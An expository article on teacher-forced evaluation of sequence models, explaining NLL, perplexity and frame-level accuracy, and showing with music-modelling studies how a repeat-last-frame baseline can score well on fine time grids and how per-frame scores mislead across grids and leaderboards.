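# Teacher-forced evaluation of sequence models: how scoring each step from the true history can reward trivial continuations

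## What is teacher-forced evaluation, and why is it the usual way to score a sequence model?

A sequence model is a program that takes the beginning of an ordered series and gives probabilities for what comes next, such as the next word of a sentence, chord of a hymn, or image of a video. Teacher-forced evaluation is the usual way to measure how good such a model is. The evaluator takes a real sequence that the model did not train on, shows the model the true beginning, and records how much probability it gave to the true next step. The evaluator then reveals that step and repeats the process to the end of the sequence, so the model always predicts from the true history and never from its own guesses. In free-running evaluation, the model generates a continuation from its own earlier outputs, and the evaluator judges the result. One such run is called a rollout.

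The two kinds of evaluation can disagree badly, especially on sequences that change slowly. A predictor that always predicts that the next step will equal the last one (the repeat baseline) can get a very good teacher-forced score on such data, even though it would repeat the same step forever if it ran on its own outputs.

### One melody, scored and generated

"Frère Jacques" opens with the notes C, D, E, C. Suppose a model has seen the first C and gives probability 0.5 to another C, 0.4 to D, and 0.1 to everything else combined.

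Under teacher forcing, the evaluator records 0.4, the probability the model gave to D, the note that came next. The model gave C the highest probability, but the history for the next step is still C, D because that is the tune. Under free running, the model draws a note from its own probabilities. Half the time it draws C, which makes the next history C, C, and anything the model has learned about what follows C, D goes unused in that rollout. *ROTE* (2026), a benchmark of how well neural networks memorise symbol sequences, describes the same difference in terms of sampling. Teacher forcing takes its contexts from the true trajectory, while a rollout takes them from the trajectory the model induces.

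### Tokens, frames and the piano roll

Each note in this example is a token, one symbol in a sequence of discrete symbols. In text, a token is usually a piece of a word. *Controllable AI* (Amo Alonso and Pavone, 2026) uses "token" more broadly, for any unit into which a generative model breaks a signal, whether text, audio or image.

Music with several voices needs a second unit, the frame. A frame is one time slice of a sequence sampled on a regular grid, such as the notes sounding in one sixteenth note, or one image of a video. A frame of four-part music holds four tokens, one pitch for each voice. Temporal resolution is the number of frames that represent a given stretch of time. If every note of "Frère Jacques" lasts a quarter note, the opening notes C, D, E, C take four frames on a quarter-note grid. On a sixteenth-note grid they sound the same but take sixteen frames, because each note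 fills four frames in a row.

The resulting grid, called a piano roll, has pitches along one side and time steps along the other, with a mark wherever a pitch is sounding. In *Counterpoint by Convolution*, Huang, Cooijmans and colleagues (2017) built one for each of the four voices in Bach's chorales. Each roll covered 53 pitches and 128 sixteenth-note steps, and they assumed that each voice sings exactly one pitch at every step. These rolls don't mark where notes start, so a held C looks the same as a C struck twice.

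### The chain rule, with numbers

The score rests on the chain rule of probability. The probability of a whole sequence is the product of each step's probability given all the earlier steps:

P(x₁, x₂, …, x_T) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(x_T | x₁, …, x_T₋₁)

This holds for any sequence. *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (Bachmann and Nagarajan, 2024) uses it to define the probability that a language model gives to a complete response, because the model only outputs probabilities for one token at a time.

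Here are the first three notes of the tune. The probability at each step is for the true note, given the true notes before it.

| Step | History shown | True note | Probability | NLL in nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | C | 0.5 | 0.693 |
| 2 | C | D | 0.4 | 0.916 |
| 3 | C, D | E | 0.8 | 0.223 |
| Total | | | 0.16 | 1.833 |

The last column is the negative log-likelihood, or NLL: minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what happened. Lower is better, and a model that was certain and right pays zero. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. Logarithms turn the product into a sum, which is convenient, because the raw probability of a long sequence is a number too small to be of much use. (Some work on text uses base-2 logarithms and reports bits per character. One nat is about 1.44 bits.)

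Dividing the total by three gives an average of 0.611 nats per step. Perplexity is the exponential of that average, here 1.84, which means the model did as well as one choosing blindly among 1.84 equally likely notes. Per-step accuracy is a cruder measure, the share of steps at which the model's most probable option was the true one. If C was the favourite at step 1, the accuracy is two out of three, with the miss at step 2. It would still be two out of three if the model had given D a probability of 0.04 instead of 0.4.

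The reported NLL depends on whether the evaluator averages over tokens or frames. In a chorale, the NLL of a frame is the sum over its four voices, so a model that guessed uniformly among 53 pitches would score ln 53, or 3.97 nats, per token and 15.9 nats per frame.

The 0.16 is exactly the probability that this model, running free and sampling from its own probabilities, would produce C, D, E, so showing it the true history does not inflate the likelihood. To produce that melody, the model must produce C and then D before it reaches E, which means it sees the true history at every step. *ROTE* uses the same identity for the chance that a rollout reproduces a target sequence without a mistake. The teacher-forced score would be the same whether the other 84 percent of rollouts were pleasant variations on the tune or noise.

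### How much truth the model sees

Evaluators differ in how often they hand the model the truth, and three practices are worth keeping apart.

Revealing the true token after each prediction gives the model the most help. A language model's test loss or perplexity is normally computed this way, as in the table above. In four-part music, the model sees the true soprano before it predicts the alto, and the true soprano and alto before it predicts the tenor.

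Huang and colleagues revealed the true notes to the model only at the end of each frame. Their procedure scores the model's prediction of the true note in one voice, then has the model sample its own note for that voice. The model then predicts the true note in the next voice given the sampled note, whether or not the sample was correct. After all four voices are done, the true chord replaces the sampled one and the next frame begins. They preferred this procedure because it lets errors build up within a chord, which they thought gave a more representative measure of the model as a generator.

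It also changes what the score measures. Suppose two voices always sing the same note, C or E with equal chance, and a model has learned this perfectly. If the model gets the truth after every token, its loss is ln 2 on the first voice and zero on the second, or 0.69 nats in total. If it gets the truth only after each frame, its sampled first voice differs from the real one half the time, and it then gives the real second voice a probability of zero. Averaging the frame's probability over many runs gives 0.25, or 1.39 nats. The loss has doubled for the same model and the same music, and it is no longer the chain-rule negative log-likelihood (NLL). Framewise and notewise NLLs therefore shouldn't share a column in a table. Under both rules, though, the model always has the true previous chord, which is all that a repeat baseline needs.

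Free-running evaluation gives a model the least true history, supplying it only in an opening prompt. *K-Forcing* (2026), which proposes a way to generate several tokens at once, started its models from the same 64 tokens of real text and let them write the rest. *Tight Sample Complexity of Transformers* (2026), a theoretical paper, goes further by scoring only the final generated token and treating everything between prompt and answer as auxiliary computation. The prompt can also be empty, as in the free-generation test on text in *The Lattice of Transition Laws* (2026).

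### Why it is the default

Teacher-forced evaluation is probably the usual choice mainly because it takes less computation. The evaluator has every true prefix before the evaluation starts, so there is no rollout to run, as Amo Alonso and Pavone point out for training. A transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, can process the whole sequence and predict every position in a single pass. Each prediction gives zero weight to later positions, so it doesn't depend on them. *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* (2026) describes the procedure for question answering, which is to join the question to the correct answer, run the model once, and read off its prediction for each answer token. Generating a thousand tokens one at a time takes a thousand passes, and each must wait for the previous one to finish. The saving is smaller for recurrent networks,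 which carry a hidden state forward from step to step.

Scoring true tokens at true prefixes also involves no random draws, so the same model and text give the same score every time. (The framewise variant is an exception because it samples within each chord.) Free generation needs repeated runs, and *The Lattice of Transition Laws* reports its free-running results over three sampling seeds. In its teacher-forced test, the true characters replace the model's guesses before the next step, so a bad draw cannot affect later steps.

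Teacher-forced evaluation is also exact. The NLL is computed directly from the probability the model assigns to real data, so it requires no opinion about what good output looks like. Once a rollout has left the true sequence, there is no true next token to compare it with, and the evaluator needs another standard. *Evaluating Tiny Recursive Models Across Training for Code Generation* (2026) reports teacher-forced perplexity, but scores free-running output with BLEU, a measure of word overlap with a reference text, and with ratings from another language model. *K-Forcing* used GPT-2-Large, an older language model, to compute the perplexity of the completions, and a newer one to choose between pairs of them. Each of these standards misses some kinds of error.

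Finally, teacher-forced evaluation is a convenient default because its score is the quantity that training already minimises. In Bachmann and Nagarajan's definition, teacher-forced training maximises the sum of the log-probabilities of the true next tokens, each given the true tokens before it. The NLL is the negative of that sum. Anyone who has trained a model this way therefore already has the code to evaluate it, and can plot the training and evaluation losses on one chart to look for overfitting.

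### From a training method to a test

The term "teacher forcing" comes from training. Williams and Zipser (1989), in *A Learning Algorithm for Continually Running Fully Recurrent Neural Networks*, studied networks whose outputs feed back into them as inputs. When such a network is untrained, an early mistake spoils the input to every later step. The remedy was to replace a unit's actual output with the desired value, or "teacher signal", in all later computation. They wrote that they were naming a technique already in frequent use, in a passage quoted in Machine Learning Mastery's *What is Teacher Forcing for Recurrent Neural Networks?* The network's actual output still counts towards the error but is not fed back as input.

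Engineers who fit models to measurements of physical systems use other names for the same two ideas. They call prediction from measured past outputs "one-step-ahead prediction" and prediction from the model's own past outputs "free-run simulation". *Parallel Training Considered Harmful?* (2017) also gives the terms "series-parallel" for training on measured outputs and "parallel" for training on the network's own outputs. The second term can confuse modern readers, because a computer cannot run "parallel" training in parallel across time steps.

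Teacher-forced evaluation is much older than its name. In *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951), Shannon estimated how predictable English is by having people guess the next letter from the preceding text. In one experiment, as Mahoney describes it, the subject saw the previous 100 characters and kept guessing until the guess was right. Wrong guesses never became part of the text. Because Shannon was studying English itself, the true history was the right one to show.

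More recent work also uses teacher forcing to test output quality, where the chain rule no longer justifies it. In *Beyond Error Propagation in Neural Machine Translation*, Wu, Tan and colleagues (2018) used it as a diagnostic, feeding translation models the true preceding words at test time to find out how much harm the models' own mistakes were doing. When an evaluator instead reports the result as translation quality, the score describes a sentence that no model wrote on its own, because the model chose each word after seeing a different stretch of the correct translation.

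An evaluator can compute a score correctly and still learn very little about what the model would produce. In *Is EEG-to-Text Feasible in Real-World Scenarios?*, Zhang, Bao and colleagues (2026) tested systems meant to turn recordings of brain activity into sentences. One system, BrainBART, scored 39.1 on an established dataset when it was given the true preceding words and 13.8 when it had to use its own. These are BLEU-1 scores, which count matching single words. Exposure bias, the mismatch between training on true histories and generating from the model's own outputs, could explain some of that drop. But when the researchers trained and tested BrainBART on random noise instead of brain recordings, it scored 39.5 with the true words supplied, which exposure bias cannot explain. The system did not need the brain signal to get its score, and the score alone would not have revealed this.

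## How can a model that only repeats the last frame score well?

At ten frames a second, a two-second chord fills twenty frames, and nineteen of them match the frame before. Under teacher forcing, the repeat baseline therefore gets nineteen of the twenty right, although it encodes nothing about chords. It misses only the first frame, and that error does not carry over because each prediction starts from the true previous frame.

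### A melody that mostly holds

In a made-up melody with K possible pitches, the pitch changes with probability c at each frame. When it changes, the other K − 1 pitches are equally likely. The repeat baseline is right whenever the pitch stays the same, so its accuracy is 1 − c.

Its NLL is another matter. A predictor that is certain of a repeat gives every change a probability of zero, and a single change then makes its total infinite. The likelihood needs a softer version. Call it the holding model: it gives the last pitch a probability of 1 − c and divides the remaining c evenly among the others. It is calibrated, meaning that its probabilities match how often each thing happens. When the pitch holds, the model pays −ln(1 − c). When the pitch changes, it pays −ln(c/(K − 1)), which is the same as −ln c + ln(K − 1). Holds make up a share 1 − c of the frames and changes a share c, so the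 average is

NLL per frame = −(1 − c) ln(1 − c) − c ln c + c ln(K − 1) = H(c) + c ln(K − 1)

The first two terms sum to H(c), the entropy of a yes-or-no event with probability c, which is the loss from not knowing when the pitch will change. The last term is the additional loss from not knowing which pitch it will change to.

No model can beat this score on the melody as described, because the melody has no other structure to learn. Real melodies have more, so suppose that the earlier notes always narrow the next new pitch to five equally likely candidates, as a key and a few melodic habits might. The holding model does not use this pattern, so its score stays the same. A second model has learned the pattern, so its loss for predicting the new pitch at each change is ln 5 instead of ln(K − 1). With 50 pitches and an average of one change a second, the two models compare as follows.

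| Frames per second | c | Accuracy, both models | NLL per frame, holding model | NLL per frame, five-candidate model | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 50% | 2.64 | 1.50 | 1.14 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 90% | 0.714 | 0.486 | 0.228 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 99% | 0.095 | 0.072 | 0.023 |

The holding model's NLL falls by a factor of 28 from the top row to the bottom, even though the tune is no easier and the model contains no more information about it. At 100 frames a second, its NLL is about 0.01 nats per frame on 99 of every 100 frames, and 8.5 nats on the one with the change.

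The five-candidate model saves the same amount at every change, ln 49 − ln 5 or about 2.28 nats, on any grid. Spread over more frames, that saving dwindles from 1.14 nats per frame to 0.023. (As a share of the holding model's NLL it dwindles more slowly, from 43 percent to 24, so a reader who compares ratios will notice more of it than one who compares differences.)

Accuracy shows none of the five-candidate model's lead, because it scores only the one pitch a model names at each frame. The five-candidate model gives each candidate a probability of c/5 and the pitch already sounding a probability of 1 − c, so holding is the better guess unless c is above 5/6. It is below that at all three frame rates, so the two models name the same pitch at every frame. Even a model given the next pitch, but not its timing, would always guess a hold as long as c stayed below one half.

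On a finer grid, the NLL also depends more on guessing the exact frame of a change than on guessing the note. Uncertainty about timing makes up 26 percent of the holding model's NLL at two frames a second and 59 percent at 100 frames a second.

The same problem weakens training, because the NLL is also the training loss, and learning melody lowers it by only 0.023 nats per frame. *Next Forcing* (2026), which trains a robot model to predict video and actions together, reports something similar. At high frame rates, adjacent chunks of video are nearly identical, so a model can predict the next chunk by copying what the last one looked like. At 50 frames a second, a model that had to predict several chunks ahead succeeded at 70.2 percent of tasks after 5,000 training steps, compared with 45.5 percent for a comparison model. By 50,000 steps the gap was only 3.2 points, so copying seems to have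 mainly slowed the comparison model's learning.

### When copying beat trained models

Researchers have often used frame-level accuracy for polyphonic music, where a frame holds several notes. For each frame, this is the number of correctly predicted notes divided by the number of notes that appear in the prediction, the true frame, or both.

*Modeling Temporal Dependencies in High-Dimensional Sequences* (Boulanger-Lewandowski, Bengio and Vincent, 2012) reports both accuracy and log-likelihood for about twenty models on four collections of music. One baseline was a bell curve centred on the previous frame, which amounts to repeating that frame with some noise. On a collection of classical piano pieces, its accuracy was 25.50 percent. Of the twelve other models that used earlier frames, ten had lower accuracy than this baseline, including the model with the best log-likelihood of all. By log-likelihood,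 ten of the twelve did better than the baseline. The highest accuracy was 28.92 percent, from a recurrent network combined with a restricted Boltzmann machine (RBM), a network of on-off units that learns which combinations of notes tend to occur together.

Copying was less competitive on a collection of folk tunes, where it scored 55.69 percent and the best model scored 75.40 percent. But a reader who saw only the accuracies for the piano pieces would have thought most of the trained models worthless, and the likelihoods don't support that conclusion.

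Crestel and Esling (2017), in *Live Orchestral Piano, a system for real-time orchestral music generation*, found and explained a starker case. They wanted a program that would turn piano music into an orchestral score as the pianist played. For training and testing, they collected 223 piano scores with matching orchestrations by well-known composers. The task was to predict the current orchestral frame from the true preceding orchestral frames and the current piano frame. They compared five predictors: random notes, the repeat baseline, and three kinds of RBM. They also varied the number of frames per quarter note.

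| Predictor | Accuracy at 4 frames per quarter note (%) | Accuracy at 8 frames per quarter note (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Random notes | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Repeat baseline | 61.79 | 76.41 |
| Plain RBM | 7.67 | 4.56 |
| Conditional RBM | 5.12 | 34.25 |
| Factored gated conditional RBM | 33.86 | 43.52 |

The repeat baseline scored highest by a wide margin on both grids, without using the piano part. Its score was almost 15 points higher on the finer grid. A copying rule has nothing to train, so the whole rise came from the change of grid. The two conditional RBMs also improved, which Crestel and Esling attribute to the task becoming simpler.

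It is harder to judge how much of the baseline's margin came from the measure. The learned models were weak, and the collection was small for an orchestra of 28 instruments. The models also generated their frames by random sampling, which lowers accuracy even when the probabilities are perfect. In the made-up melody at ten frames a second, a calibrated model that sampled its predictions from its own probabilities would match about 81 percent of frames, while the repeat baseline matches 90 percent.

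The learned models did some copying too. An RBM's sampler needs a starting point, and the previous orchestral frame was the obvious choice. When Crestel and Esling tried this, the sampler often ended on the same frame, so they switched to random starting values. They concluded that frame-level accuracy was highly biased towards models that repeat their last input, and proposed an event-level accuracy that counts only the frames where the orchestra changes.

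### Ten chord labels a second

Accuracy discards the probabilities, so likelihood might distinguish more clearly between a musical model and one that only repeats the last label. Korzeniowski and Widmer (2017), in *On the Futility of Learning Complex Frame-Level Language Models for Chord Recognition*, tested this on annotated pop songs, sampled at ten chord labels a second. The 25 possible labels were twelve major chords, twelve minor chords, and "no chord". They compared a Markov chain, which predicts the next label from the current one alone, with an LSTM, a recurrent network that can carry information across many steps.

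The LSTM scored only slightly better than the Markov chain, with an NLL of 0.266 nats per frame against 0.273. The Markov chain was slightly better on frames where the chord stayed the same (0.044 against 0.046), and the LSTM was better on frames where the chord changed (5.219 against 5.420).

These figures imply that about 4.3 percent of the frames were changes. With that share and 25 labels, the formula for the holding model gives an NLL of about 0.31. On this estimate, knowing which chord tends to follow which lowered the NLL by about 0.04 nats per frame, and everything else the LSTM had learned lowered it by a further 0.007.

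Both models did worse than uniform guessing at the frames where the chord changed. The typical probability of the correct new chord was 0.0054 under the LSTM and 0.0044 under the Markov chain, compared with 0.04 under a uniform guess. Neither model could predict exactly when the chord would change, so both kept most of their probability on the chord already sounding. Their low scores at these frames are therefore not a sign of bad harmony.

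Korzeniowski and Widmer then removed durations from the data, so that each chord appeared once however long it lasted. The LSTM's NLL was now 1.62 nats per chord and the Markov chain's was 2.28, a lead of 0.66 for the LSTM. In the made-up melody, the better model's lead per change was the same on every grid, but here the LSTM's lead at a change was only 0.20 nats when the models were trained on frames. So the frame-level LSTM had probably learned less harmony, and its score also reflected less of what it had learned.

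Short training sequences could also explain the difference, since the frame-level LSTM trained on stretches of 100 labels, which cover ten seconds of music and only four or five chords. However, stretches of up to 50 seconds did not improve the results. Korzeniowski and Widmer attributed the difference to the time grid, because a model has to predict holds well to score well, and any probability it moves to possible new chords reduces the probability of a hold. They described the chord-level experiment as preliminary.

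The LSTM's small lead disappeared inside a complete chord recogniser, which also uses the audio. With the best of three audio models, the version with the Markov chain labelled 78.9 percent of the music's duration correctly, and the version with the LSTM 78.7 percent. The LSTM needed an approximate search for the best chord sequence, which may have lowered its score. A follow-up, *Improved Chord Recognition by Combining Duration and Harmonic Language Models* (2018), used one network to model which chord follows which and another to model how long chords last. The combined system did better than existing temporal models.

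### One network, five time steps

In *Music Language Models for Automatic Music Transcription*, Ycart (2020) trained the same simple LSTM on piano music at five time steps and compared it with the repeat baseline at each. The training and test music was the first minute of each piece in a public archive of 307 classical pieces. Each frame listed the 88 piano keys as on or off. The network output a probability for each key, and a threshold determined which keys counted as predicted notes.

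The F-measure combines precision, the share of predicted notes that are right, with recall, the share of true notes that the model predicts. Cross-entropy is the negative log-likelihood of a frame when the model predicts each key separately.

| Time step | F-measure, repeat baseline | F-measure, LSTM | Cross-entropy, repeat baseline | Cross-entropy, LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 ms | 96.7 | 96.7 | 1.25 | 0.892 |
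| 48th note | 83.8 | 84.1 | 5.78 | 2.76 |
| 180 ms | 61.6 | 61.4 | 15.2 | 6.09 |
| 16th note | 60.8 | 63.3 | 15.1 | 5.4 |
| One step per new onset | 41.1 | 46.2 | 24.1 | 7.77 |

The LSTM's F-measure is highest at the time step where it improves least on copying the last frame. At 10 milliseconds, a common time step in audio analysis, both score 96.7. With one step per new onset, the LSTM scores half as much but beats copying by five points. That lead comes entirely from recall, since the LSTM found 53.8 percent of the true notes and copying found 41.2 percent, at about the same precision.

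The LSTM has a lower cross-entropy than the repeat baseline in every row, but part of its lead at 10 milliseconds comes only from better calibration. To avoid infinite losses, Ycart gave the baseline a fixed probability of 0.999 for every key it copied. By a rough calculation from the thesis's figures, a copying model with two fitted rates, one for notes that end and one for notes that begin, would score about 1.04. That would close more than half of the gap without modelling anything else about music.

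A sixteenth note in these pieces lasts 180 milliseconds on average, so the rows for 180 milliseconds and for sixteenth notes can be compared. Copying does about equally well on the two grids, but the LSTM beats it by 2.5 points on the musical grid and trails it by 0.2 on the clock-time grid. The scores therefore depend on more than the number of held frames. A grid that follows the beat also lets a model learn when changes are likely, which is the H(c) part of the formula.

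The network's raw probabilities showed that it had learned this. It slightly lowered the probabilities of the notes already sounding and raised some others every quarter note on the sixteenth-note grid (every fourth frame) and every eighth note on the 48th-note grid (every sixth frame). These intervals match beats and half-beats, where notes change more often. The pattern was absent with 180-millisecond time steps and faint with 10-millisecond ones. With the longer time steps, the network also gave some probability to notes that were missing from the score but belonged to the scale of the piece, so it had learned roughly which notes were likely.

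The standard metrics penalised a model for expecting a change on a beat where nothing changes, or a fitting note that the composer did not write, though Ycart regarded both habits as good musical sense. The F-measure penalises such an expectation only if it crosses the threshold. Ycart wrote that repeating the last frame was a very good strategy on the 10-millisecond grid, "but that does not make a good model of music". The thesis proposes several new measures, including a cross-entropy computed only on transition frames.

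### Do researchers still count frames?

These experiments date from 2012 to 2020 and used models that are tiny by present standards, so 33.86 percent is a poor guide to how well a current network could orchestrate. The repeat baseline's figures still apply, because any model tested on the same grid would have to beat 76.41.

Recent work on music audio still reports frame-level scores, usually alongside other scores. Most of these systems transcribe a recording or a video. They are not given the true previous frame, so their evaluation involves no teacher forcing and a model cannot score well just by copying that frame. As in the older experiments, though, the scores are averaged over frames, and held frames far outnumber changes.

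*Sound and Music Biases in Deep Music Transcription Models* (2025) treats two kinds of score as standard. The frame-level score compares two piano rolls cell by cell. The note-level scores compare two lists of notes and count a note as correct only if its pitch is right and it starts within 50 milliseconds of the true onset. Stricter versions also check when the note ends and how loud it is.

The gap between two systems can look much larger at the note level than at the frame level. *Multi-Task Multi-Frame Visual Piano Transcription* (Kim, Sohn and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that transcribes piano playing from silent video of the keyboard. Its frame-level F-measure was 90.9, against 82.2 for the best earlier system by that measure. When a note counted only if its start and end were both within 50 milliseconds of the true times, the scores were 89.5 and 55.4, so the gap grew from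 about 9 points to 34. A reduced version of the new system, which predicted only which keys were being held, scored 0.8 points lower than the full version at the frame level and 8.1 points lower at the note level.

In *Evaluating High-Resolution Piano Sustain Pedal Depth Estimation with Musically Informed Metrics*, Zhang, Fang and colleagues (2025) object to frame-level scores because "not all frames matter equally". To score holds separately from changes, they labelled each frame as part of a pedal press, hold or release. Their best model had an F-measure of 0.89 on holds, 0.70 on presses and 0.72 on releases. Telling the model which notes were sounding raised its frame-level F-measure for pedal on or off by about 3 points, but raised its F-measure by 9 points on presses and 11 on releases.

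*Chord Recognition with Deep Learning* (Lardet, 2025), a student thesis, tested a standard chord recogniser on pop songs. Only 4.4 percent of the frames, each about 93 milliseconds long, contained a chord change. The recogniser labelled 37 percent of these transition frames correctly and 61 percent of the others, for an overall accuracy of 60 percent. Raising accuracy on transition frames to match the others would have added about one point to the overall figure, so a researcher tuning the system for overall accuracy would have had little reason to work on them.

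The share of changes is close to the 4.3 percent implied by Korzeniowski and Widmer's figures, as expected, since the two datasets overlap and the frame rates are similar. A predictor that only repeated the previous frame's correct label would be right about 95 percent of the time on these songs, whereas the network, which worked from the audio, was right 60 percent of the time. The network erred in the opposite direction from the repeat baseline by predicting too many chord changes, an average of 168 per song compared with 104 in the annotations.

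A reader can allow for held frames if a paper reports the score for copying the last frame. Many papers don't, at least in the neighbouring field of world models, which predict how a scene will develop. *Persistence Floors* (2026) checked papers in that field for this baseline and marked several "no baseline".

Some researchers address the problem before training by choosing a coarser time grid. *Generative Modeling of Bach-Style Symbolic Music* (2026) sets the time step separately for each piece, to the shortest note length that accounts for more than 20 percent of its notes. The stated purpose is to keep the models from constantly having to process held notes. This should work, but it loses some of the shorter notes, and a frame can last a sixteenth note in one piece and an eighth note in another.

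## How can scores at different time steps be compared?

A per-frame score depends on how many frames the evaluator cuts the music into, so scores from different grids need a common unit. The beat is a convenient unit for written music, and the NLL per beat is the NLL per frame multiplied by the number of frames in a beat. On Bach's chorales, moving to a finer grid greatly lowers the NLL per frame but raises the NLL per beat.

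### The same chorales on three grids

Huang and colleagues scored two models on the chorales at three temporal resolutions. One was Coconet, their own convolutional network, which learns to fill in missing notes of a score from whichever notes it can see. The other was their version of RNN-NADE. This model joins a recurrent network to a neural autoregressive distribution estimator (NADE), which gives a probability to a whole chord by predicting its notes one after another. In the scores below, both models predict the frames in time order. (Coconet scores much better in random order, but then it often sees later notes.)

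| Model | Unit | Quarter-note grid | Eighth-note grid | Sixteenth-note grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RNN-NADE | nats per frame | 5.03 | 3.78 | 2.05 |
| Coconet | nats per frame | 7.79 | 4.21 | 2.22 |
| RNN-NADE | nats per quarter note | 5.03 | 7.56 | 8.20 |
| Coconet | nats per quarter note | 7.79 | 8.42 | 8.88 |

The top two rows are the published scores. From the coarsest grid to the finest, the NLL per frame falls by 59 percent for RNN-NADE and by 72 percent for Coconet. Huang and colleagues suspected that this drop was an artifact of the metric, which increasingly rewards a model for holding notes as chord changes become rarer. They had added the finer grids because they thought quarter notes were too coarse to convey counterpoint, so the scores improved as the music became more detailed.

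The bottom two rows show the published scores multiplied by 1, 2 and 4, the number of frames in a quarter note on each grid. The loss now rises by 63 percent for RNN-NADE and 14 percent for Coconet.

The unit also affects how large the gap between the two models seems. RNN-NADE leads by 0.17 nats per frame on the sixteenth-note grid, which looks close to a tie, but the same lead is 0.68 nats per quarter note.

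### Why the total rises

The three grids are nested, so every time point on a coarser grid is also on the finer ones. The GitHub user czhuang explains in *JSB-Chorales-dataset* that each version of the data keeps the pitches heard at its own time points. The quarter-note version is therefore every fourth frame of the sixteenth-note version, and a model on the finer grid has to predict those frames as well as the ones between them.

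Suppose a soprano sings C on one beat and E on the next, and a model gives the E a probability of 0.5. On a quarter-note grid, the loss for that frame is 0.69 nats. An eighth-note grid adds a frame halfway between the beats, where the soprano might have passed through D. If she holds the C and the model gave that a probability of 0.8, the loss for the added frame is 0.22 nats. If the loss for the E is still 0.69 nats, the total for the beat rises to 0.92 nats, while the average per frame falls to 0.46.

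The chain rule makes this general. For any one model,

−ln P(fine grid) = −ln P(coarse grid) − ln P(detail in between | coarse grid)

and the last term can't lower the total, because no probability exceeds 1. The best possible predictor therefore always has a total at least as high on the finer grid. Networks trained separately on each grid could break the pattern if, for instance, the coarse-grid network had learned badly. Neither model in the table does.

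RNN-NADE scores 5.03 nats per frame with quarter-note steps, 3.78 with eighth notes and 2.05 with sixteenth notes. If nothing ever changed between the beats, and the model predicted this with certainty, the extra frames alone would lower the score to 2.52 and then to 1.26, well below the actual scores. Measured per quarter note, moving from quarter notes to eighth notes adds 2.53 nats, and moving on to sixteenth notes adds only 0.64. This fits music with many passing eighth notes and few sixteenths.

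In written music, the total eventually stops rising as the time grid gets finer. *Coupled Recurrent Models for Polyphonic Music Composition* (2018) trains models on about 2,300 musical scores in which every note starts and ends on a multiple of 1/48 of a beat. The paper proves that refining the grid beyond that point adds nothing to the total, because each new frame is a copy of the one before. The proof assumes a model that assigns probability 1 to those copies, which a trained network would have to learn to do from the data.

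Changes in a performance can fall at any moment, so there is no such natural stopping point. On the made-up melody, which changes once a second on average, the holding model's loss is 7.14 nats per second at 10 frames a second and 9.49 at 100. Almost all of the extra 2.35 nats comes from locating each change ten times more precisely, which adds ln 10, or about 2.30 nats, per change.

### A leaderboard with two units

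Public leaderboards for the chorales list RNN-NADE at 5.56 and Music Transformer at 0.335 in the same column, but this roughly seventeenfold gap comes mostly from a difference in units. Boulanger-Lewandowski and colleagues reported 5.56 nats per quarter-note frame. *Music Transformer* (Huang, Vaswani and colleagues, 2018) reports 0.335 nats per voice in each sixteenth-note frame. A quarter note has four voices and four such frames, so the Music Transformer score converts to 0.335 × 4 × 4, or 5.36 nats per quarter note.

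That leaves a lead of 0.20 nats, or about 4 percent. But this figure understates Music Transformer's advantage, because the model's total also covers the detail between the beats. By the chain rule, its total for the quarter-note frames alone would be 5.36 or lower. A fairer comparison is with RNN-NADE on the same grid, where the version by Huang and colleagues scored 8.20. Music Transformer's total is 2.84 nats lower, or 35 percent, so the newer model is much better, but far less than seventeen times better.

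The chain-rule argument allows some comparisons of total loss across grids. If a model scored on the finer grid has a lower total than a model scored on the coarser one, it is also better on the coarser grid, provided that both scores are true likelihoods on the same music. If its total is higher, the totals don't show which model is better, because the extra loss may come from the extra detail.

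Even with the units matched, Music Transformer's score is for the validation set, which researchers use to choose between versions of a model, while RNN-NADE's is for the test set. This difference probably matters little. *Improving Polyphonic Music Models with Feature-Rich Encoding* (Peracha, 2020) reports both scores for another model, and they differ by 0.006 nats per note, or about 0.1 nats per quarter note.

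Sources also disagree about the grid used for the 5.56 result. Boulanger-Lewandowski and colleagues say only that the time step is an integer fraction of the beat. The dataset's documentation and Huang and colleagues give quarter notes, but Walder (2016), in *Modelling Symbolic Music*, describes the same files as eighth-note data. If Walder were right about the chorales, 5.56 would convert to 11.12 nats per quarter note. Quarter notes seem more likely, because the later version of RNN-NADE scored 5.03 on that grid, which is much closer to 5.56 than the 3.78 it scored on the eighth-note grid.

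How notes are scored within a frame makes a larger difference. On the sixteenth-note grid, Coconet's frame-wise score of 2.22 converts to 8.88 nats per quarter note. In frame-wise scoring, the model sees its own guesses for the other voices until the frame ends. Huang, Vaswani and colleagues scored Coconet again in time order, but revealed the true note after each prediction, and got 0.436 nats per note on the validation set, or 6.98 nats per quarter note. The drop of 1.90 nats is nearly three times RNN-NADE's lead over Coconet on this grid.

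The scoring method could even reverse the order of RNN-NADE and Coconet. A NADE normally computes a chord's probability by conditioning each note on the true notes before it. If Huang and colleagues scored RNN-NADE that way, its 8.20 should be compared with Coconet's 6.98, which is better.

RNN-NADE and Music Transformer also predict slightly different things within a frame. RNN-NADE predicts whether each of 88 piano keys is on or off, without assigning notes to voices, while Music Transformer predicts the pitch in each voice.

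### When one model has an extra token

Peracha's own model, TonicNet, shows that losses per token may not be comparable even when everyone reports them on the same grid. TonicNet is a recurrent network that predicts a chord label at each sixteenth-note step before it predicts the four notes. Software derives the true label from those four notes, and under teacher forcing the model receives this label before it predicts any of them.

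TonicNet's leaderboard score of 0.220 nats is the average loss on the notes, excluding the chord labels. The notes are easier to predict because the label has already revealed much of the harmony. With the labels included, TonicNet's average is 0.317, compared with 0.335 for Music Transformer. But TonicNet's average is over five tokens per step and Music Transformer's is over four. Music Transformer has the lower total loss, at 5.36 nats per quarter note against TonicNet's 6.34, although Peracha concludes from the averages that TonicNet is better.

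The same correction affects the paper's main finding, that a model improves when it is trained to predict chords as well as notes. Without extra training data, adding chord labels lowered TonicNet's average loss from 0.497 to 0.422 nats per token but raised its total from 7.95 to 8.44 nats per quarter note. For a transformer in the same paper, the average fell from 0.544 to 0.503 and the total rose from 8.70 to 10.06.

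These totals may be somewhat too high as scores for the notes alone, because they leave out the probability that the model produces the right notes after a chord label that doesn't match them. A model that has learned what the labels mean should rarely do this, so the correction is probably small. Chord labels may still help a model compose, but the lower average loss is poor evidence that they do.

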